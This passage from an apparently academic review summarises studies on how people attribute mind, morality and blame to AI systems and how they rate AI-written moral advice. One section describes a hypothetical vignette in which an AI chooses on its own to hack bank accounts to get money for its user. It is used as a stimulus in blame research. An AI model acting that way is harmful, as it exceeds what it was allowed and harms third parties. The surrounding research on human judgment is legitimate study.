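Among the AI systems, Ladak and colleagues modelled moral agency as

predicted moral agency = 31.5 + 0.28 × agency + 0.26 × experience

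Someone who rates an AI ten points higher on agency therefore tends to rate it nearly three points higher on moral agency, and a rating ten points higher on experience goes with almost the same increase. The researchers stress the link with experience because it seems specific to AI. For the other entities, experience had no relation to moral agency once the model controlled for agency (a slope of −0.01).

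The size of that link depends on the statistical model, however. A single model fitted to all 26 entities gave slopes for AI systems of 0.36 for agency and 0.10 for experience. Both capacities are associated with moral agency in either model, but only the earlier model gives them nearly equal weight.

Perceived mind also explains little of why people hold some systems more responsible than others. Agency and experience together account for 11% of the variance in moral agency. People rated Cicero highest in agency of all the AI systems, but in moral agency they rated it above only the Roomba and AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go. The equation predicts that the 18-point gap in agency between Jennie and Cicero corresponds to a difference of about 5 points in moral agency, but the Tesla and the Roomba differ by 31 points in moral agency.

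Ladak and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how much harm a system could do, since a car can kill someone. If so, their moral agency questions partly measure how dangerous a system is. An evaluator who used those questions to compare a driving system with a board-game program could find a large gap in scores even if people thought both had the same mental capacities.

### Agency and experience, varied separately

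Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, ran a randomised experiment with 625 UK participants. Each participant read a description of Alice, who was either a human or one of four machines. The four machines differed in whether they were described as capable of agency and whether they were described as capable of experience. Participants then read nine stories and rated how wrong, harmful and intentional Alice's action was. In one story she digs through a grave without noticing it, and in another she consistently gives women lower raises than equally good male colleagues.

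The researchers wanted to know how people combine harm and intention when they judge wrongness, so they fitted this equation:

$$W = b_0 + b_1H + b_2I + b_3HI$$

*W*, *H* and *I* are the ratings of wrongness, harm and intention, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The last term allows harm to count for more when the act also seems intentional. The estimates were:

| Who acted | Equation |
|---|---|
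| Human | *W* = 0.161 + 0.204*H* + 0.372*I* + 0.226*HI* |
| Machine, high agency | *W* = 0.198 + 0.215*H* + 0.222*I* + 0.310*HI* |
| Machine, low agency | *W* = 0.198 + 0.380*H* + 0.222*I* |

For the low-agency machine, people put a lot of weight on harm whether or not the act seemed intentional. For the high-agency machine, as for the human, harm mattered more if the act seemed intentional. The difference is clearest at the extremes, so here is what the equations predict for a terrible accident (*H* = 1, *I* = 0) and an equally terrible deliberate act (*H* = 1, *I* = 1):

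| Predicted wrongness | Human | Machine, high agency | Machine, low agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrible accident | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Terrible deliberate act | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Low perceived agency makes the machine's accident look worse and its deliberate act look milder. The simple equation for perceived-mind bias adds *β* points to a rating for each unit of perceived mind. It can't describe this pattern, because *β* would have to be negative for accidents and positive for deliberate acts. In a test with equal numbers of these two cases, the effects would nearly cancel out. The average ratings of the high-agency and low-agency machines would differ by only about 0.01, so an evaluator who looked only at the averages would conclude that perceived agency made no difference.

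Across all combinations of harm and intention, judgments of the human and the machine differed by an average of 0.030 for high agency and 0.068 for low agency, or about 0.12 and 0.27 points on the original five-point scale. Both differences are small, and Zhang and colleagues give no margin of error for either.

Their equations show no effect of experience because they dropped it from them. They had first analysed the data with and without a separate baseline for each participant, and no effect of experience was significant in both analyses. A real but modest effect could easily have gone undetected.

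"Agency" may also be too broad a name for what changed. The researchers checked that the descriptions had worked by asking about self-restraint, memory and telling right from wrong. As with Gray's original scale, we can't tell whether planning or moral understanding made the machine seem more like a human.

### Why surveys give experience more weight

Zhang and colleagues found a robust effect only for agency, while Ladak and colleagues emphasise experience. The findings are compatible because Ladak's participants judged how responsible an entity could be in general, while Zhang's judged how wrong particular acts were. People who believe a machine can feel might think it more appropriate to hold it responsible, without changing how they weigh harm against intention.

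Joo's survey, *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, also found a larger role for experience than for agency. Joo gave 180 people stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas, and asked them to divide 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Each extra point of perceived experience, on a seven-point scale, was associated with 4.1 percentage points more responsibility for the AI, compared with only 1.0 for each point of perceived agency.

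*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, a study of 199 mock jurors, found at most weak links between the fault jurors assigned to an AI system and the agency or experience they saw in AI. The correlations were 0.12 for agency and 0.11 for experience, and both intervals included zero. However, the researchers asked about the AI systems that jurors used in daily life rather than the ones in the cases, which may have weakened the correlations.

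Perceived experience may predict judgments in surveys partly because few people attribute any to AI. Two thirds of the mock jurors gave AI a zero for both pain and pleasure. People who give higher ratings may see human qualities in machines generally, and that tendency could affect their judgments in other ways.

Measurement error could also inflate the apparent effect of experience. If a survey measures agency less reliably than experience, a statistical model can attribute some of agency's effect to experience. This may have happened in Ladak's survey, where the two agency items were less consistent with each other than the two experience items (reliability of 0.83 against 0.97). This kind of error can't explain Joo's result, because the agency items in that study were more reliable than the experience items.

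The two beliefs are also hard to change separately. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* reports four preregistered experiments in which 2,702 people read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing the AI as sentient increased its perceived autonomy more than describing it as autonomous increased its perceived sentience. Sentience also increased moral concern for AI more than autonomy did, while autonomy made AI seem more threatening than sentience did.

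None of these outcomes is a judgment of something the AI did. But the experiments suggest that a chatbot's claim to have feelings could change moral judgments by making the chatbot seem more autonomous, even if perceived feelings have no effect of their own. A study that varies emotional language should therefore measure perceived agency as well as perceived experience.

### Inferring morality from intelligence

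AI companies mostly advertise how intelligent their systems are. Myers and Everett ran nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants to test whether people take intelligence as a sign of morality (*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*).

In one study, participants read that experts had rated an AI called OmegaAI, or a man called Tom, as either extremely high or very low in intelligence. They expected the agent to be more moral when it was described as intelligent, and the difference in intelligence accounted for about 11% of the variance in morality ratings after setting aside the other factors. Participants who read that an agent was highly moral also thought it more intelligent. So if a rater scores the same system as both wise and good, one score may have influenced the other.

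Other studies used a procedure that Myers and Everett call augmentation, in which participants rate the same agent twice:

1. They read that OmegaAI has low intelligence and rate its morality, trustworthiness and dangerousness from 1 to 7.
2. They read that a breakthrough in machine learning has rapidly made it far more intelligent. (Tom takes a pill.)
3. They rate it again.

The breakthrough changes only intelligence, so if the morality rating rises, participants must have inferred the moral improvement. In the first such study to include both agents, OmegaAI's morality rating rose by about 1.1 points and Tom's by about 0.2.

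People can reasonably expect a more intelligent system to understand ethics better, so Myers and Everett asked separately about moral understanding, such as knowing norms and explaining judgments, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help and avoiding harm. (They call moral understanding "moral competence", but Haas and colleagues use that term more broadly.) They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve goals, whatever those goals are.

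After the augmentation, participants rated OmegaAI about 2.5 points higher on moral understanding and about 1.8 points higher on moral motivation. Tom's rating for understanding rose by about as much, but his rating for motivation rose by only 0.8. So participants expected an AI to care more about people once it had become better at achieving goals of any kind.

A final study told the same kind of story, but asked participants directly how much each quality would change instead of having them rate the agent twice. These are the effects for the AI, in standard deviations:

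| Quality | Rated before and after | Rated directly as a change |
|---|---|---|
| Moral motivation | +1.07 | +0.92 |
| Trustworthiness | +1.05 | +0.78 |
| Danger | −0.17 | +0.46 |

The effects on motivation and trust are large in both formats, but the effect on danger changes direction. Across the nine studies, higher intelligence made AI seem more dangerous in four, less dangerous in two, and neither in the other three. Myers and Everett think intelligence makes an AI seem more able to cause harm but less inclined to, and that the balance between the two varies. Evaluators therefore shouldn't assume that an AI rated high on trust would be rated low on danger.

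The effect would probably be smaller between two good chatbots than in the augmentation studies. Rating the same agent twice, with a dramatic change in between, encourages people to give different answers. The studies that gave each participant only one description avoided this problem and still found the inference. But they too compared very high intelligence with very low, and people may think a very unintelligent AI is too simple to have morals.

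#### Right for the wrong reason

Whether it is a mistake to infer goodness from intelligence depends partly on philosophy. According to the Orthogonality Thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012, a system could combine high intelligence with almost any goal. Stuart Armstrong, who also defended the thesis, suggested that a chess computer would not begin to feed hungry people however well it played. Others think that intelligence and goodness are connected. Socrates argued that nobody does wrong knowingly, and some modern philosophers hold that anyone who recognises a moral reason has at least some motivation to act on it.

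Myers and Everett accept that more capable models today tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety work, such as training on human feedback and testing models for bad behaviour before release. A capable model that never had such training, or that someone has retrained to remove its effects, doesn't show the same agreement. So people who infer good morals from intelligence may be roughly right about current commercial models, but for the wrong reason.

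Suppose an evaluator compares a model with a copy that has had its safety training removed. Both are equally fluent and knowledgeable, so raters who go by apparent intelligence will expect the same good motives from both. Their character ratings could then miss the difference the evaluator most needs to find. Myers and Everett also worry that if people assume smarter systems are automatically safer, they may stop demanding the safety work that makes the assumption roughly true.

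### Blame for the AI, its developer and its user

If people blame an AI more because they see more mind in it, they might blame the humans involved less. Joo tested this in two experiments. In the first, 163 participants read about an AI that made unfair decisions about vaccines or censored important news. Some read about an AI with a name and a personal profile. In the vaccine story, the AI was Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking, had a dog and loved *Star Wars*. The others read about an AI with no such description.

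The profile raised perceived agency from 2.9 to 3.7 and perceived experience from 1.5 to 2.1, on seven-point scales. Participants also blamed the AI about 0.7 points more, but they didn't clearly blame the programmer, company or government less. Because perceived agency and experience rose together, the experiment can't show which of them caused the extra blame.

In the second experiment, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old, then divided the responsibility among the parties. They assigned more to the AI and less to the company when the AI was described as "Tony", who played guitar and could make intentional decisions. Both differences were barely significant (p = 0.04 and 0.045), and Joo used one-tailed tests, which test for a difference only in the expected direction. Ordinary two-tailed tests would roughly double these p-values, so neither difference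 would be significant.

The drop in the company's share may also come from the response format. Suppose a participant would give an AI 2 points of blame, its programmer 4 and its company 6 if each had a separate scale. As shares of 100%, these become 17%, 33% and 50%. If a friendly profile then raises the AI's blame to 3, the shares become 23%, 31% and 46%. The programmer's and company's shares fall even though the participant blames them as much as before. Joo's survey and second experiment used shares and found less blame for the company, while the first experiment used separate scales and didn't.

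#### Who chose the harmful act

Blame also depends on how much the AI decided for itself. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* reports an experiment in which an AI hacks bank accounts to make money for its user. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions, with a little over 50 people in each, and asked them to rate blame from 0 to 100:

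| Version | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|
| User orders the AI to hack the accounts | 47 | 87 |
| User asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 74 | 50 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |

Participants blamed the AI much more when it chose the harmful method. Letting it choose the goal as well gave it far more autonomy but did not change how much they blamed it. Perhaps they were mainly considering who had decided to break the law.

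To compare blame for an AI and a human who did the same thing, the researchers then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking:

| What the agent did | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 57 | 87 |
| Hacked on someone's orders | 47 | 87 |
| Asked only for money | 26 | 50 |
| Chose to hack when asked for money | 74 | 94 |

The human received more blame in every role. The human hacker received 40 points more blame than the AI hacker when following orders, and 20 points more when choosing the method. This fits the idea that people excuse an AI partly because they think that, unlike a human, it can't refuse orders. But the swapped version used a separately recruited sample, so differences between the two samples may have affected these gaps.

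In another version, the researchers added a developer who had skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Participants considered the developer an important cause of the harm, and their ratings of the user fell while those of the AI hardly changed. When the researchers divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, blame for the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so raising one party's rating didn't require lowering another's. But people may still blame each party less when a story has more characters.

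#### Where blame goes when the AI can't take it

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, each mock juror judged two of four cases. In one, a scammer used AI to clone a voice for a fake kidnapping, and in another, an AI system deleted a business's data. Jurors first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. About 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case. After the researchers explained that an AI is not a legal person and can't be at fault, jurors divided the fault again among the other three.

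One might expect the company to take over the AI's share, but often it didn't. Three jurors started from the same division in a case about a leaked manuscript, and each ended somewhere different:

| Percentage of fault | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| First juror, afterward | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second juror, afterward | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
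| Third juror, afterward | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The first juror moved all the AI's fault to the company. The second increased everyone's share in proportion, and the third moved fault from both the AI and the company to the victim and the user.

The frequency of such shifts depends on how much of the AI's fault the company should have taken on. If it should have taken on all of it, some went to the victim or user instead in 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI. If it is acceptable for everyone's share to rise proportionally, the figure is 27%. The study had no comparison group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, so some of the changes may have occurred only because people reconsidered their answers.

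Jurors' explanations suggest that they disagreed about how much autonomy the AI had. In the deleted-data case, one juror gave the AI 65% of the fault because it hadn't checked with anyone, and put no separate blame on the company. Another argued that the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it. An evaluator who wants to know whom people blame should therefore tell them what the AI could decide for itself. Leaving the AI off the list of answers won't reveal how much people blame its developer, because they may shift some of the AI's blame to the user or the victim.

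### Human-like wording with little effect

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, found little sign that human-like language in general makes people hold AI more responsible, though Joo's profile of Tay might suggest that it does. They gave US participants seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms, and answered questions about AI's risks and benefits.

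The study had 815 participants, including 97 who read a different set of articles that warned of catastrophic dangers from AI. Hou and colleagues compared the human-like and plain versions using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of 13 outcomes, including all three responsibility rankings, and was inconclusive on the other.

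The articles about danger made participants more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, so reading can change those opinions and the questions can detect it. But the articles didn't clearly change any of the responsibility rankings. Those rankings may be hard to change, or too coarse to show a small change, since each party can only come first, second or third. For language models alone, the result for the AI's own responsibility was inconclusive.

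Hou and colleagues also made much smaller changes than Joo did. They altered phrases in articles about a whole technology, whereas Joo turned one AI into a character with a dog and described something bad it had done. And because Hou and colleagues didn't measure perceived agency or experience, we can't tell whether their wording made people see more mind in AI. Evaluators probably needn't worry much about an occasional "the model thinks" in their instructions, but they shouldn't give only one of two systems a name and personality.

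### Cues and the judgments they affect

In this table, "strong" evidence comes from several randomised experiments that agree, and "moderate" evidence comes from one reasonably sized experiment or a few small ones. "Weak" evidence is barely significant, inconsistent or only correlational.

| Cue | Capacity it shifts | Judgment affected | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying that a machine has agency | Agency, including telling right from wrong | Harm and intention affect wrongness more as they do for humans | Moderate (Zhang and colleagues) |
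| Saying that a machine can feel | Experience, and also autonomy | More moral concern for AI; no reliable change in how people judge wrongness | Strong for concern (*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience*); weak for wrongness (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Saying that an AI is highly intelligent | Intelligence, from which people infer moral understanding and motivation | Higher morality and trust; inconsistent effect on danger | Strong for morality and trust, weak for danger (Myers and Everett) |
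| A name, hobbies and personality | Agency and experience together | More blame for the AI; less for the company only when shares must total 100% | Moderate for the AI, weak for the company (Joo) |
| Showing that the AI chose the harmful method | Autonomy | More blame for the AI and less for the user | Moderate, from one type of story (*Human Attribution of Causality to AI*) |
| Human-like phrases in articles about AI | Not measured | No clear change in who people hold responsible | Moderate evidence of little immediate effect (Hou and colleagues) |
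| The type of product, such as a car or a chatbot | Agency and experience, but probably also expected harm | Moral agency | Weak as evidence about mind, because it is a correlation (Ladak and colleagues) |

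## Rating moral text: authorship and style

Most of the experiments so far asked people to judge something an AI did in a story, but someone evaluating a chatbot can judge its actual answers. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers and concluded that evaluations of language models' ethical competence focus mainly on whether the models match human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios. That tests a model's verdicts but provides little evidence about its reasons. To evaluate the reasons as well, researchers often have people score a piece of moral reasoning or advice.

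A reader's score for a moral text can depend on who the reader thinks wrote it and how it is written, as well as on how good the reasoning is. Hiding the author's identity doesn't fully remove the effect of authorship, because readers will still imagine an author.

### GPT-4 against undergraduates

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, compared moral explanations by students with explanations by GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. In an ordinary Turing test, a computer passes if judges can't tell its answers from a human's, so it could fail by answering too well. The researchers therefore also asked which answers people thought were better. The experiment went as follows:

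1. Sixty-eight students in an introductory philosophy course explained in a few sentences why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong. Five acts were harmful, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral.
2. Two trained raters picked the best student answer for each act. GPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers kept its first answer each time.
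3. Participants read the ten pairs of answers side by side. They weren't told that a computer had written any of them. For each pair they answered ten questions, such as "Which responder is more morally virtuous?", by choosing one answer or "no preference".
4. They guessed what kind of people had written the answers.
5. The researchers revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, and participants tried to pick it out.

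The analysis covered 286 US adults. For each quality, the researchers scored a participant's choice in each of ten pairs as −1 for GPT-4, +1 for the student and 0 for no preference, so totals could run from −10 to +10. The table shows GPT-4's average lead out of ten pairs, without the minus sign.

| Quality | GPT-4's lead |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 |
| More rational | 2.40 |
| Participant agrees more | 2.10 |
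| More trustworthy | 1.54 |
| More virtuous | 1.17 |
| Fairer | 1.12 |
| A better person | 1.08 |
| More compassionate | −0.01 |

On the remaining questions, raters did not clearly judge either answer to be more biased or more emotional. GPT-4 had its largest leads on intelligence and rationality, smaller ones on moral character, and none on compassion.

The overall effect size, *r* = −0.64, counts as large, and the minus sign means it favours GPT-4. But this *r* is a test statistic divided by the square root of the number of participants (−10.88/√286), so it mostly measures how consistently people leaned towards GPT-4, not how far they leaned. Averaged over the ten qualities, the typical participant chose GPT-4 in only 1.4 more pairs than they chose the student. For comparison, choosing GPT-4 four times, the student three times and neither three times would give GPT-4 a lead of one.

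#### Who the readers thought they were rating

Before anyone mentioned AI, only seven participants guessed that a machine had written some of the answers. Most of the others (153 people) thought undergraduates had written them. More participants may have suspected a machine, because the question listed three groups of students and "some other source", and someone with only a vague suspicion might have picked a student group. The participants also had little experience with language models at the time. Readers today would probably recognise a chatbot's style more often, so anyone who repeats the experiment needs to check again whether participants suspect a machine.

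The blind ratings are thus ratings of imagined humans. When participants chose GPT-4's answer as the work of a better person, they were probably picturing a thoughtful student. This keeps perceived mind roughly equal within each pair, which helps in comparing the texts, but it also means that nobody judged GPT-4 itself to be virtuous. At the end of the survey, after learning about the chatbot, participants rated their willingness to ask an AI for moral advice at only 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

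Once they knew that each pair contained a chatbot's answer, 80.1% of participants identified it in more than half of the pairs. The typical participant got seven out of ten right. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's answers by their higher quality, but one of their results counts against this. GPT-4's lead was larger for harmful acts than for breaches of convention, so if quality had been the main clue, participants should have identified its answers more often for harmful acts. They did slightly worse (70% correct against 73%). When asked how the answers differed, participants most often selected word choice and length (about 70% each).

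#### What the comparison group and length do to the result

People in the experiment preferred GPT-4's answers to good answers from introductory philosophy students, but they might not prefer them to answers from experts, or from adults who were trying hard to help someone. The selection favoured the students, because the raters chose the students' best answers while GPT-4 had one attempt at each question. GPT-4's lead therefore can't come from cherry-picking.

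Length is harder to rule out as an explanation for GPT-4's lead. Its answers were much longer at first, so Aharoni and colleagues asked it to stay under 600 characters. Its final answers averaged 405 characters, 25% more than the students' 324. They deliberately left this gap because forcing an exact length might have made GPT-4 write unnaturally. That makes the comparison more realistic, but we can't tell how much of the lead comes from the extra length. Checking whether the lead shrinks when the answers are similar in length wouldn't settle this, because there are only ten pairs.

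In the pair about the robbery, the two answers make much the same points. The student writes that the robber harmed an innocent man to feed his addiction. GPT-4 puts this in terms of the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy" and a cycle of addiction and harm. A reader could reasonably find GPT-4's answer clearer or more complete, but that gives little reason to think its author is a better person.

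### Is it only style?

A reply in *Scientific Reports*, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes GPT-4's apparent moral superiority to the language it used. The original data are compatible with this, since a longer, more formal answer would probably seem more intelligent and rational but not more compassionate, which is the pattern in the table. Better reasoning could produce the same pattern, though. Aharoni and colleagues also point out that style and content are hard to separate, because readers infer an author's meaning from the choice of words.

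Whether style biases a rating depends on what raters are asked to judge. Clear writing should raise ratings of how useful advice is, since people can't use advice they don't understand. But a formal vocabulary is irrelevant to judging which author is more virtuous.

Garcia and colleagues tried changing the style of AI answers. They had 30 people and two GPT-3.5 models answer 60 scenarios of three kinds. Non-moral scenarios were about things like when to buy a computer. Impersonal dilemmas, such as the trolley case, involved indirect harm, and personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge case, involved direct harm. They then gave a model real human answers as examples and had it rewrite the older model's answers to look more human, using at most two very short sentences and occasional spelling mistakes. Another 230 people each read human answers mixed with AI answers from one of three sets: the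 older model's, the newer model's or the rewritten ones.

In personal dilemmas, readers agreed more with the newer model than with humans. The older model's lead over humans was not statistically significant, and it showed no lead after rewriting. Garcia and colleagues take this as evidence that writing quality affects how acceptable a moral judgment seems. However, their main test compared all three sets of answers at once, including the newer model's, which were not rewritten. It therefore doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting, especially since the older model had no clear lead beforehand. Cutting an answer to 120 characters can also remove some of its reasons.

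In the same experiment, longer answers and answers without typos seemed more like AI, but neither feature predicted whether readers agreed. This is compatible with the reply to Aharoni, because people can admire how someone argues and still disagree. The style of an answer may well affect ratings of the author's intelligence more than agreement with the verdict.

### GPT-4o and GPT-4 against an expert

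Comparing AI with an expert avoids the problem of weak human answers. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from ordinary people and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* Ethicist column. According to the summary in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), participants who didn't know the source rated GPT-4o's advice higher than the human advice, including Appiah's, on qualities such as trustworthiness and correctness.

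Meincke and colleagues note that GPT-4o's training data overlapped in time with at least some of the columns, so it might have included Appiah's published answers. A high rating would then partly reflect memorization of his advice.

The researchers used 20 dilemmas that the column had published after GPT-4's release. They showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that the two sources would write in a similar style. In a pilot study with ethics experts, business students and an online sample, some participants rated single pieces of advice from 1 to 7 for usefulness, without knowing the source. GPT-4's advice averaged 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, with a 95% interval from −0.26 to 0.48. Others saw both pieces of advice and chose GPT-4's as the more useful 57% of the time.

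The preference for GPT-4 is much clearer among ordinary readers than among experts. The online sample chose GPT-4 in 59.6% of cases, and the experts chose it in 55.5%. But only 17 experts, all academics or clergy, responded, and some of them gave ratings instead of choices. The interval for the experts' preference runs from roughly a third to three quarters, so they may have clearly preferred either source.

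GPT-4 did about as well as Appiah when its style resembled his, whereas it had beaten the students on most qualities. The comparison with Appiah involved both a stronger writer and a matched style, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how current systems compare with human writers. Readers' reactions to text they believe an AI wrote may change more slowly than the models do.

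### When readers guess the author

Garcia and colleagues told participants from the start that they would read both human and AI answers, and paid them a small bonus each time they correctly guessed an answer's source. Participants guessed correctly 64% of the time for the set with the older model and 71% for the set with the newer one.

Participants agreed more with answers written by humans in the non-moral scenarios, and more with answers written by AI in the personal dilemmas. But in all three kinds of scenario, including the personal dilemmas, they agreed more with answers they guessed were written by humans.

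These findings don't contradict each other. Suppose readers see 100 human answers and 100 AI answers to personal dilemmas and guess the source correctly 65% of the time. In this invented example, the cells show how many answers they agree with:

| | Guessed human | Guessed AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a human | 39 of 65 | 14 of 35 | 53 of 100 |
| Written by AI | 28 of 35 | 39 of 65 | 67 of 100 |
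| Total | 67 of 100 | 53 of 100 | |

The AI answers were more popular than the human ones, by 67 to 53. The answers that readers thought were human were also more popular, by the same margin, because readers especially liked the AI answers they mistook for human ones.

#### Which came first, the guess or the disagreement?

Garcia and colleagues call their result an anti-AI bias, but readers may also have guessed "AI" because they disliked an answer. That alone could create a sizeable gap in agreement between answers guessed to be human and answers guessed to be AI. Suppose a reader agrees with 60 of 100 answers without considering the source, then guesses "human" for 60% of the answers they agreed with and 40% of the others. The reader guesses "human" for 52 answers (36 + 16) and agreed with 36 of them, or 69%. The reader guesses "AI" for the other 48 (24 + 24) and agreed with 24 of them,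 or 50%, which is 19 percentage points lower.

The bonus may have encouraged this, since a participant who thinks AI gives worse answers has a financial reason to guess "AI" for a bad one. An earlier version of the paper, *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2025), suggested that people might agree with an answer first and then credit it to a human, to avoid the discomfort of preferring a machine's judgment.

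A feature of the text could also cause both the guess that an AI wrote it and the disagreement. Words about costs and benefits, such as "lives" and "save", were associated with disagreement, and in the rewritten set similar words led readers to guess AI. If readers dislike an answer that weighs one life against five, and also think it sounds like a computer, their guesses and agreement will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

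Asking raters to guess the source helps check whether a blind rating was blind. But an evaluator shouldn't estimate perceived-mind bias by comparing the answers raters guessed were AI-written with the rest. To measure how beliefs about the source affect ratings, researchers have to randomly assign what they tell raters about it.

### When researchers assign the label

In their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues randomly divided 642 people into three groups. The first group read only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. The other two groups read both pieces of advice and chose the more useful one, one group with true source labels and the other with none.

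| What participants saw | Chose AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with labels | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without labels | 53.7% |

The labels reduced the share of choices for AI by about seven percentage points. The researchers decided at random who saw the labels, and the advice was identical, so people guessing "AI" for advice they disliked can't explain the drop.

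The larger jump from 27.4% to 46.8% is less informative because the question also changed. The first group said whom they would like to ask, and the second said which advice was more useful. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge this, but attribute the jump to people seeing how good the advice was. As with driving decisions, people may prefer a human to decide and still see nothing wrong with the machine's decision. In four of the 20 dilemmas, including one about moving beach gear that someone had left unattended, people chose the AI less often after reading the advice. The researchers noticed that Appiah had given clear instructions in these cases, while GPT-4's advice had been more abstract.

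Participants who read the advice also rated it from 1 to 7. These are the averages implied by the researchers' statistical model:

| | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.90 | 5.05 |
| Appiah | 5.18 | 4.94 |

The labels lowered GPT-4's average rating by 0.15 and raised Appiah's by 0.24, which moved the comparison 0.39 points in his favour. The drop for GPT-4 isn't significant by itself, so much of the shift may be a bonus for the expert rather than a penalty for the machine. Since the label identified Appiah as an expert, part of the bonus could be respect for expertise, which an anonymous human wouldn't receive.

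#### Human labels can hide bad reasoning

*Label Over Logic* (Nahar, Tripto et al., 2026) found a much larger effect of labels, though on ratings of logic, not ethics. In the study, 505 participants each read 32 comments on news articles and rated each comment's logical accuracy from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy. One argued that fear of snakes had long saved Nepalese lives, so people should stick to the tradition. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see one of four labels on all the comments, or no label. Humans had in fact written every comment with AI assistance.

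| Label | Average rating of comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Participants rated the comments with sound reasoning about the same under every label. When the reasoning was bad, the human label raised the rating by nearly a full point compared with no label, but the AI label didn't lower it. Participants who thought a human was the main author also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they read less critically.

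The unlabelled comments scored surprisingly low, with readers judging the fallacies as strictly as those who saw the AI label. One would expect readers to assume that a person had written a news comment, as nearly all of Aharoni's participants did with the moral explanations. Perhaps people in 2026 no longer assume a human author, or perhaps an explicit human label makes a comment seem more trustworthy than one that people merely suppose is human.

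If moral text works the same way, the average effect of a label will depend on the share of bad answers in the test. With fallacies in half the comments, a human label raises the average by about 0.95 × 0.5, or roughly 0.5 points. With fallacies in one comment in ten, it would raise the average by only about 0.1. An evaluator who tested the label on mostly good answers could conclude that it hardly mattered and miss its effect on the worst answers, which are often the ones a safety evaluation is meant to find.

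Neither experiment measured how much of a mind people attributed to the author. Garcia and colleagues suggest that people may favour human answers simply because they regard humans as their own group, which wouldn't require any view about whether an AI can plan or feel. The label effects are evidence that believed authorship biases ratings, but they don't establish how much of that bias comes from perceptions of mind.

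### Distrust of utilitarian advisers

An adviser's recommendation can also change how people see the adviser. Utilitarian advice favours whatever does the most good overall, even if that means sacrificing one person to save five. Earlier research found that people tend to have less trust in humans who recommend pushing someone off a bridge to save others. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) used four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants to test whether this also applies to AI advisers. In the first study, 1,008 people in the UK saw either human or AI advisers, some of whom recommended the sacrifice while others opposed it.

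Across the studies, people trusted AI advisers less than human ones, and they were particularly averse to utilitarian advisers, whether human or AI. They also expected AI to make utilitarian decisions. Even participants who agreed with an AI's advice expected to disagree with it in future more than they would with a human. A model may therefore score well when evaluators ask whether people agree with one answer but badly on the question "Would you trust this adviser next time?", because responses to the second question depend more on people's expectations about AI.

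In the study by Garcia and colleagues, readers treated talk of costs and benefits as a sign of AI, even though the models were no more utilitarian than the human participants. In personal dilemmas, the newer model was less utilitarian than the participants. If an evaluator compares two models on sacrificial dilemmas and one explains its reasoning in terms of lives saved, raters may mark that model down because they disagree with it, because it reminds them of a machine, or both. Recording each answer's verdict lets the evaluator at least compare answers that recommend the same thing.

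Distrust doesn't necessarily stop people from following advice. Myers and Everett describe an experiment by Krügel and colleagues in which participants read ChatGPT's advice on the footbridge dilemma. The advice changed how acceptable they found the sacrifice, and did so just as much when they knew it came from ChatGPT as when they thought it came from a human adviser. So a low trust rating is weak evidence that a chatbot's moral advice is harmless.

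### Good moral text and moral competence

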